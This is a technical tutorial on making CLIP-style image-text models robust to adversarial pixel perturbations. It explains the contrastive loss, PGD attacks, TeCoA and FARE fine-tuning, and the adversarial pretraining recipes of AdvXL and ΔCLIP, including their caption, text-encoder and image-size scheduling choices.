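# Training CLIP-style models adversarially from scratch on web-scale data

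## How CLIP classifies images, how attacks break it, and what fine-tuning repairs

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that produce similar vectors for an image and a caption that belong together. It is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model can sort photographs into categories without having been trained on labelled examples of them, and many multimodal language models use its image network to process images. But an attacker can make the model misclassify a photograph practically every time by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

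Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training the network on images that an attack has already altered. Engineers usually do this briefly on a finished CLIP model, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. The alternative, adversarial pretraining, trains the image network from random initialization on altered versions of a very large collection of web images. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, but the model loses much of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

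### Two encoders and the contrastive loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder $f$ turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder $g$ turns a text into a vector of the same length. Most work on robust CLIP models uses a vision transformer (ViT) as the image encoder. This network cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. In the name ViT-L/14, L means large and 14 means that each patch is 14 by 14 pixels.

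Training runs in batches of $N$ pairs; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. Within a batch, the training program compares every image with every caption, which gives a table of $N \times N$ similarities. The $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The similarity of image $x_i$ and text $t_j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{f(x_i)^\top g(t_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|g(t_j)\|}$$

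It lies between −1 and 1 and ignores the lengths of the vectors. The contrastive loss, as Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write it, combines two probabilities for each pair:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ number the pairs in the batch, $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The value $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability of the right image for caption $i$, out of all images. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms over the batch:

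$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log p_i + \log q_i\big)$$

It is small when both probabilities are close to 1, so training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the predicted probabilities. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with one caption and 0.25 with another. The model treats the two as almost equally likely at $\tau = 1$, but favors the first by about 148 to 1 at $\tau = 0.01$. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, with 0.01 as the lower limit.

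### Zero-shot classification

Radford and colleagues point out that each training step amounts to a small classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class, in which captions define the classes. Classifying into real categories reuses the same ability. For a list of $K$ class names $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the user puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The model then assigns an image $x$ to the class whose text vector is closest:

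$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(T(c_k))\big)$$

where $T(c_k)$ is the sentence for class $c_k$ and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. This is zero-shot classification, since the model has had no training on that set of classes.

The wording of the sentence affects accuracy somewhat. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. It has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by using one sentence template and another 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images.

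Once the user has computed the text vectors, they stay fixed, so the predicted class depends only on the vector the image encoder produces. An attacker who can alter the image therefore only needs to move that vector closer to a wrong class's text vector than to the right one's.

### The attack budget

A threat model states what the attacker may do. In the work on robust CLIP models, the attacker usually knows the model completely, including its weights, and may change every pixel of the image by a small amount. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no single number may change by more than the attack budget ε. If $x$ is the original image and $z$ the altered one, the condition is

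$$\|z - x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

with $i$ running over all the colour values of the image. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can use the full allowance everywhere at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and many tiny changes in a coordinated direction can move the image vector a long way.

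*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as noticeable on close inspection. The original CLIP has no resistance at either level. On thirteen datasets other than ImageNet, its ViT-L/14 version averaged 73.1% on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 0.0% under attack at 2/255 (robust accuracy). A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack and its budget are also given, and it covers only the kind of change that the threat model allows. Rotating or shifting an image, for example, usually exceeds the ℓ∞ limit even though the change would barely matter to a person.

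### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a harmful change within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence. For a zero-shot classifier it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
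2. Compute the classification loss for the correct class, and its gradient with respect to every colour value. The gradient shows whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
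5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the weights of the network, $y$ the correct class, sgn the sign of each entry and $\Pi$ the projection. PGD-10 means ten rounds. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, a colour value can reach its limit after four rounds, and the other six let it turn back if the gradient changes sign. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε and has no chance to correct itself.

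PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible image. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find anything much worse. But their images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and PGD with few steps can miss harmful images. Researchers therefore test trained models with stronger attacks such as APGD, which adjusts its own step size.

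### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. In practice, for each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the altered ones, and takes one ordinary training step on them. It has to rerun the attack at every step because the previous step changed the weights.

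Adversarial training with a PGD-10 attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network before the pass that updates the weights, so each image takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Training on hundreds of millions of web images is already expensive without this increase, so researchers who wanted a robust CLIP model started from one that was already trained and briefly fine-tuned its image encoder.

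### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, introduced this approach in 2022. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, reported an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Their method leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the image encoder to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. For an attacked image $z$ with correct class $y$, the loss is

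$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(z), g(T(c_y)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(z), g(T(c_k)))/\tau\big)}$$

This is the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with a fixed list of 1,000 class sentences in place of the captions in the batch. PGD searches for the $z$ within the budget that makes the loss largest, and training then reduces the loss at that $z$.

Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE in 2024, identified two faults in this loss. It uses only the text vectors of the ImageNet classes, so training can distort an image's position relative to all other texts. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the vector's length can drift. Changes in length don't affect zero-shot classification, but they can harm multimodal language models, which use the vector without normalizing it.

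FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) does without text and labels. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original image encoder and requires the vector of the attacked image to stay near the one that the original CLIP gave to the unaltered image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|f(z) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The expression on the right is the squared distance between the two vectors. The unaltered image is within the budget, so a loss near zero means that the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the original does, too. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that if an image's new vector is close to its original one, its cosine with any text changes little. The guarantee therefore extends to classes outside ImageNet, but only for images whose two vectors are close. Training minimizes the distance only on ImageNet photographs, so it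 may remain large for satellite pictures or car models.

On unaltered ImageNet validation images, the mean squared distance from the original CLIP vectors was 292.7 for TeCoA⁴ and 47.6 for FARE⁴, as expected from the difference between their losses. The superscript gives the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255, so both models were trained at 4/255.

Both methods require only short training runs. The original TeCoA run lasted ten epochs (passes through ImageNet) with PGD-2 at a budget of 1/255, on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. For their comparison on ViT-L/14, Schlarmann and colleagues ran both methods for two epochs with PGD-10, which they estimated took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. This is consistent with a rough count. Two epochs are 2.56 million images at eleven passes each, or 28 million passes, while CLIP's 32 epochs of 400 million images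 are 12.8 billion. Average robust accuracy on the thirteen datasets at 4/255 rose from zero to 31.9% for TeCoA⁴ and 32.4% for FARE⁴.

Newer methods outperform TeCoA and FARE, but researchers still use them as baselines and build on them. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one copy of the encoder with the TeCoA loss and another with the FARE loss, then merges their weights.

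### The clean zero-shot gap

The clean zero-shot gap is how much zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images a model loses when it is made robust. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.9% for the original ViT-L/14 and 43.9% for FARE⁴ on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. FARE⁴ is the same network after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning accounts for the entire 25-point gap.

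Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable when training for robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task where it provably is. The task is to predict a label that is either +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are mostly random noise, but each leans towards the label by a tiny amount η. Averaging these weak features cancels the noise and predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can make the weak ones lean the other way, so that the same classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. Using only the strong feature gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, and more training data does not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

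The proof applies to an artificial distribution, and how closely photographs resemble it at 4/255 has to be tested experimentally. Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern on real images, where adversarial training could improve clean accuracy with little training data but reduced it with the full datasets. However, their datasets were small, with a few fixed classes, and CLIP covers a much wider range of images and texts.

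Comparisons between fine-tuning methods suggest that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained and tested several methods at 2/255 on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Mean clean accuracy was 49.2% for TeCoA, 57.1% for FARE and 59.6% for their own method, which penalizes shifts of the image vector most heavily in directions that matter to the text encoder. Robust accuracy rose in the same order, from 26.3% to 29.3% to 35.1%. The most robust method therefore lost the least clean accuracy, which would be surprising if the loss came purely from gaining robustness, though it was still six points below the original CLIP's 65.6%.

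Xing and colleagues blame the training data and the loss. ImageNet is narrow compared with the web, and a classification loss ties many different photographs to one sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", whereas CLIP learned from individual captions. They instead fine-tuned CLIP on a million image-text pairs from the web, using its original contrastive loss, and outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods across 14 datasets. The results improved steadily as they added more pairs.

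Wang and colleagues go further. They suspect that brief adversarial fine-tuning severely overfits the encoder to ImageNet, because ImageNet is less diverse than CLIP's original training data. If so, much of the gap in clean zero-shot accuracy comes from fine-tuning briefly on narrow data, and relatively little comes from robustness itself. An image encoder trained on attacked images from the start, with data as broad as CLIP's, should then resist attacks and keep most of its clean accuracy.

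## Setting up the objective: adversarial images, captions and a frozen text encoder

Adversarial pretraining keeps CLIP's contrastive loss but computes it on adversarial images. For each batch, the training program first alters the images to match their captions as poorly as the perturbation budget allows, then updates the image encoder so that the altered images match their captions again. Two projects have done this on more than a billion web images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, and *Double Visual Defense* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ΔCLIP. Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie worked on both projects, and the two objectives are nearly identical.

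### The contrastive loss on attacked images

Let $x$ be the images of a batch, $t$ their captions and $\delta$ the changes to the images. AdvXL's objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f}\ \sum_{(x_i,t_i)\in D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}\ L_{\text{CLIP}}(f, g, x_i+\delta, t_i)$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the two-sided contrastive loss and $\theta_f$ stands for the weights of the image encoder $f$. The weights of the text encoder $g$ do not appear under the minimum, because they stay fixed. The formula allows different ways of measuring the size of a change, and both projects trained with the ℓ∞ limit. ΔCLIP's objective is

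$$\min_{\theta_f}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}\ L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\, t), \qquad L_{\text{con}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\log p_i + \log q_i\big]$$

with $p_i$ and $q_i$ the same two probabilities as in CLIP's loss. AdvXL's loss halves this sum. The factor of two makes no difference to the attack, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. AdvXL's formula also places the attack inside a sum over single pairs, while ΔCLIP's treats the batch as a whole. The second notation is more literal: $q_i$ compares caption $i$ with every image in the batch, so a change to one image affects the loss of the others.

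ΔCLIP and AdvXL differ more in their training and aims than in these formulas. ΔCLIP adds a captioning loss and uses rewritten captions. It trains only on web image-caption pairs and is meant to replace CLIP itself. AdvXL uses captions to learn from web images that have no labels. It then trains on ImageNet and reports its accuracy there, so its results are not zero-shot.

Neither objective has a separate term for unaltered images. As with FARE, the perturbation budget allows an image to be left unchanged, so a small worst-case loss implies a small clean loss.

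### A batch of three pairs

In this example with invented numbers, a batch contains photographs of a dog, a bicycle and a bowl of soup, each with its caption, and the temperature τ is 0.05. The table gives each cosine similarity before and after one attack step.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
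| Bicycle photo | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.15 |
| Soup photo | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.25 → 0.20 |

Before the attack, the model gives the dog photo's own caption a probability of

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{0.30/0.05}}{e^{0.30/0.05}+e^{0.15/0.05}+e^{0.10/0.05}} = \frac{403.4}{403.4+20.1+7.4} \approx 0.94$$

The other five probabilities are 0.91 or 0.94, and the loss is 0.076.

The program then takes one PGD step on all three photographs at once, which moves the image vectors but not the caption vectors. The dog photo is now closer to the bicycle caption than to its own, so $p_1$ falls to 0.26. The bicycle caption's best match is now the dog photo, so $q_2$ also falls to 0.26. The loss rises to 0.87, more than eleven times its earlier value.

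Training then lowers the loss on the altered photographs. How strongly it pushes on each similarity follows from the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CLIP}}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\big(p_{ij}+q_{ij}-2\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=j]\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of caption $j$ given image $i$, $q_{ij}$ the probability of image $i$ given caption $j$, and the last term counts only for true pairs. For the dog photo and the bicycle caption, $p_{ij}+q_{ij}$ is 0.09 on the clean batch and 1.41 on the attacked one. The attack has made the push to separate them about fifteen times as strong. Suppose the new weights bring the attacked dog photo to similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 and leave the other two photographs unchanged. The loss drops to 0.53. A real training step changes much less than this.

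Real batches are far larger, which may affect the strength of the attack. Xing and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP with a contrastive loss on attacked web images, compared batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 pairs. Larger batches gave better clean accuracy but smaller gains in robustness. They suggest that the worst changes are harder to find for many images at once, so the attacked images end up easier for the model. Training from random initialization uses much larger batches, around 32,000 pairs in the recipe that AdvXL follows for web data, and it is not known whether the pattern continues at that size.

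### What "from scratch" covers

In ordinary CLIP training, both encoders start from random weights and learn together, as in *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024), which follows the original CLIP procedure. In adversarial pretraining, "from scratch" means that only the image encoder starts from random weights. The text encoder has already been trained with clean images.

AdvXL takes its text encoder from CLIPA, a method for training CLIP with less compute. Li, Wang and Xie introduced CLIPA in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), where they found that large encoders lose little accuracy when trained on small images and shortened captions. Their ViT-L/16 model reached 67.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after about three days on eight A100 GPUs. A smaller ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, took over sixteen times as many GPU hours to reach 67.1%. AdvXL discards CLIPA's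 image encoder and trains a new one to match the text encoder's vectors.

For ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues trained their own text encoder on clean data, with the same schedule as the later adversarial training, and then froze it. A contrastive loss can't train a text encoder without an image encoder, so this presumably required a complete clean CLIP run before the adversarial one. Anyone repeating the method would need either to do that run too or to start with a finished text encoder, as AdvXL did.

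The text encoder therefore carries over much of what a clean CLIP model has learned. It already places "a red bicycle" near "a blue bicycle" and far from "a bowl of soup", and the new image encoder has to learn to put photographs in the corresponding places. In adversarial pretraining, the image encoder starts without any features from a non-robust model, whereas TeCoA and FARE both start from the image encoder of a finished CLIP model.

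### What freezing saves

Freezing the text encoder saves computation at the training step, because the program no longer has to send gradients back through the text encoder or update it. The attack changes only the images, so the program needs to compute each caption's vector just once per batch, whether or not the text encoder is frozen. Freezing also saves memory. A ViT-H/14 CLIP model, the size of ΔCLIP, has 631 million weights in its image encoder and 334 million in its text encoder, according to *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024). The usual optimizer, AdamW, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. Together with the gradients, that would be about a billion extra numbers for the text encoder.

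Freezing may also give a better model. When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the image encoder, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 fell from 37.7% to 33.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 55.8% to 53.8%. They suspect that training distorts the text encoder unnecessarily, since the attacked images pass only through the image encoder. But they were fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP, whose two encoders were already aligned. Training both might work better or worse when the image encoder starts from random weights.

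Because a frozen text encoder takes little compute to run, AdvXL could have used a large one. Wang and colleagues tested whether this would help by training a ViT-L/16 image encoder on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web image-text pairs, with Base, Large and Huge CLIPA text encoders. The size made practically no difference. Clean accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 80.6%, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 between 62.2% and 62.3%. They settled on a text encoder of the same size class as the image encoder. The test is limited, though, because it measured ImageNet accuracy in a model that had also trained on ImageNet, where class names are short and the text encoder contributes little to the result.

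A larger text encoder could help more when captions are longer. In ordinary CLIP training with detailed captions, Li and colleagues replaced the Large text encoder of a ViT-L/16 model with a Huge one. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.2%. On COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people, the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 64.3% to 66.0%. AdvXL's result is therefore weak evidence that a small text encoder is enough for a model that has to find captions or follow long descriptions.

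### What freezing leaves undefended

The objective protects against changes to images only. The text encoder is an ordinary one, so it has no added protection against an attacker who alters the text, for example by changing one letter in a search query. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of robust and ordinary image and text encoders and found that only the models with two robust encoders withstood both kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues leave text attacks on ΔCLIP to future work.

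Narrowing this gap does not necessarily require another pretraining run. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder so that its vector for an altered sentence stays near the original encoder's vector for the unaltered one. The new text encoder therefore still works with an image encoder trained to match the original. On a news classification task with one character changed in each text, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%. Their robust image encoders came from FARE, but the method does not depend on how the image encoder became robust, so it should also work with an adversarially pretrained one.

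### Why the captions matter more under attack

In ordinary CLIP training, a poor caption gives the image encoder a poor target. In adversarial training it also misdirects the attack. Write $u_i$ for the image vector and $v_j$ for the caption vectors, all scaled to length 1. For the image-to-text half of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_i)}{\partial u_i} \propto \sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j - v_i$$

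The attack pushes the image vector away from its own caption, $v_i$, and towards the other captions to which the model assigns high probability. If the caption mentions only where a photograph was taken, the attack is unlikely to disturb the features that show what is in it, so training is unlikely to make those features robust. If the caption is wrong, the attack moves the image vector away from a false description and training pulls it back.

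*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) measured this steering on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the original CLIP. Before any attack, the images had an average similarity of 0.285 with their class label and 0.313 with a detailed generated caption. Each attack lowered similarity most with the text it targeted. An attack on the label reduced the averages to 0.120 for the label and 0.203 for the caption, and an attack on the caption reduced them to 0.199 and 0.100.

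Waseda and colleagues then fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 CLIP with a loss that combines FARE's distance term with a text term, and varied the text. Averaged over 16 datasets other than ImageNet, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 23.3% with class labels and 25.8% with captions. Shorter captions from a smaller model gave 24.7%. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the larger model's captions gave 24.3%, which they take as evidence that describing properties helps. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes the adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Differences of about a point are therefore hard to interpret, especially as they tested only 1,000 images per dataset. The robustness advantage over FARE also disappeared on the larger ViT-L/14, where their method averaged 24.7% and FARE 25.5%, though their method's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

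A test by Xing and colleagues is consistent with the comparison of labels and captions. They generated descriptions for the ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on them with a contrastive loss. Average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 36.9%, against 33.9% for an earlier method that uses class labels, although their losses also differ in other terms. All this evidence comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet, so it only indirectly supports using richer captions in pretraining.

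### Mixing web captions with synthetic ones

Web captions are often poor in this way. AdvXL and ΔCLIP were both trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion image-caption pairs from the web, filtered from 12.8 billion. One of its photographs, of a yellow train beside a lake in autumn, is captioned "Moyie BC railway". Earlier CLIPA experiments on another dataset hinted that web captions are noisy. When Li and colleagues cut the captions from 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16 or 8, giving priority to nouns, their two larger models became more accurate.

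AdvXL used the web captions unchanged. For ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues mixed them 1:1 with synthetic captions from Recap-DataComp-1B. Li and colleagues made that dataset by training a multimodal language model built on LLaMA-3 to describe images, then running it on all of DataComp-1B. The new captions are almost five times as long on average. On 10,000 examples, GPT-4V rated their fluency and fit to the image at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the web captions.

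Synthetic captions have a weakness of their own. One web caption in the dataset reads "Western Kingbird", while the synthetic caption for the same photograph describes a small gray and yellow bird on a branch. The second says more about the picture but leaves out the name of the species, which a zero-shot classifier needs. This may be part of the reason why ordinary CLIP models do badly on ImageNet when they train on synthetic captions alone. Li and colleagues tested several mixtures on a ViT-B/16 model without adversarial training:

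| Share of web captions | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO, image to caption | COCO, caption to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

The COCO columns give the share of searches in which the first result was correct. With 80% web captions, the model gained most of the improvement in retrieval and lost half a point of ImageNet accuracy, and Li and colleagues used that share in their later experiments. ΔCLIP's equal mixture lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points in this test and improved retrieval little further. It may still be the better choice under attack, where the caption also influences how the image is changed. Testing that would require adversarial training runs with different mixtures, but the runs could be much smaller than ΔCLIP's.

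### The captioning loss

ΔCLIP's training also includes a captioning loss, which Wang and colleagues took from CoCa, a 2022 image-text model from Google. In CoCa, a text decoder receives the output of the image encoder and predicts the caption one token at a time. For a caption with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and an attacked image $x+\delta$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P\big(w_m \mid w_1,\dots,w_{m-1},\, x+\delta\big)$$

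It could complement the contrastive loss because it requires the image encoder to capture more of the image. The encoder only has to recognize a dog to match the dog photo with its caption in the batch of three, but it also has to encode the background to predict "on a beach".

Wang and colleagues write that the captioning loss improved both clean accuracy and robustness in their early experiments, but they published no comparison of training with and without it. Their min-max formula contains only the contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much weight the captioning loss had and whether the attack was also designed to increase it. ΔCLIP also differs from AdvXL in its captions, text encoder and training schedule, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the captioning loss. A team with limited compute could reasonably begin with the contrastive loss alone, as in AdvXL, and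 test the captioning loss in a small run before adding the decoder at full scale.

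## Scheduling image size and attack strength

ΔCLIP and the largest AdvXL models each trained on more than five billion adversarially perturbed images, counting repeats. To reduce computation, both projects used small images and weak attacks for most of the run, then trained on far fewer images at full size with stronger attacks.

### Why small images are cheap

A vision transformer converts each patch of an image into a vector, known as a token. An image $r$ pixels wide and high, cut into patches of $p$ by $p$ pixels, gives

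$$n = (r/p)^2$$

tokens, so halving the width leaves a quarter of them. One layer of the network then needs about

$$12\,n\,d^2 + 2\,n^2 d$$

multiplications, where $d$ is the length of a token vector. The first term covers the work on each token separately, and the second covers the exchange of information between tokens. For ViT-B/16, $d$ is 768 and a 224-pixel image has 196 tokens, so the second term makes up only about 4% of the total. The cost is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens.

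| Image width in pixels | Tokens with patches of 16 | Tokens with patches of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | – | 36 |
| 96 | 36 | – |
| 112 | 49 | 64 |
| 160 | 100 | – |
| 224 | 196 | 256 |
| 336 | 441 | 576 |

Each attack step adds a pass, so training on one image with $k$ steps requires $k+1$ passes, including the one for the weight update, and roughly $n(k+1)$ units of compute. For ViT-B/16, a 112-pixel image with a one-step attack uses 49 × 2 = 98 units. A 224-pixel image with a three-step attack uses 196 × 4 = 784 units, eight times as much.

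Before AdvXL, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) increased the image size during adversarial training of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The idea came from a competition for fast training. Training used ImageNet pictures of 160 pixels, then 352, then the full image. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. The attack used one step throughout.

Small images don't suit every architecture. A Swin Transformer compares tokens within windows, typically 7 by 7, and progressively merges neighbouring tokens. With 112-pixel images, only 3 by 3 tokens remain at the end, too few to fill a window. Wang and colleagues could not train a Swin Transformer effectively for AdvXL without changing its design, and used plain vision transformers for their main models.

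### AdvXL's ablations

Wang and colleagues ablated AdvXL's schedule, changing one part at a time to see how much it mattered. They used a ViT-B/16, the smallest model in the project, and trained it on ImageNet with class labels instead of captions. By default, they trained for 200 epochs on 112-pixel images with one attack step, then for 20 epochs on 224-pixel images with three attack steps.

The table compares ways to use fewer tokens in the long first stage. Every model also went through the full-size final stage. The last column gives accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255.

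| First-stage images | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block covering half the patches | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| One block covering a quarter | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
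| Random half of the patches | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

At a quarter of the compute, resizing beats random masking by about six points on both measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that resizing loses the least information, because a shrunken photograph still shows the whole scene, while masking may remove the object. Keeping a single block of the image works better than keeping scattered patches, possibly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

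The trade-off between compute and accuracy worsens quickly below 112 pixels. Reducing image size from 224 to 160 pixels halves first-stage compute and lowers accuracy by less than a point. A reduction from 112 to 96 saves only another 7% of the compute used at 224, but lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points and robust accuracy by 2.6.

The next table varies the number of attack steps, with 112-pixel images in the first stage.

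| Steps in the first stage | Steps in the final stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no final stage | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Stronger attacks in the first stage did not help. Three steps took twice as much compute as one, left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the runs with two or three first-stage steps used a step size of 3/255 instead of 4/255. Wang and colleagues report only one result per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

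The final stage matters far more, raising clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 13.2. A full-size final stage with a one-step attack already achieves most of the robustness gain, reaching 50.6% robust accuracy. Raising the attack to three steps adds 1.9 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Two steps achieve nearly the same results as three with three quarters of the compute.

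A model trained on 160-pixel images also needed the final stage for robustness. This stage raised its robust accuracy from 43.2% to 53.9%. Its clean accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%, so measuring clean accuracy alone would have missed most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the final stage takes around 60% as much compute as the first. Counting tokens and passes gives about 80%, because the final stage processes a tenth as many images but uses eight times as much compute on each. Wang and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that using the same compute to lengthen the first stage gave significantly worse results. The final stage takes less compute relative to the first when the first is longer. For the ViT-H/14 that AdvXL trained on DataComp-1B, the same count gives about 7% for the 224-pixel stage and another 3% for a short stage at 336 pixels.

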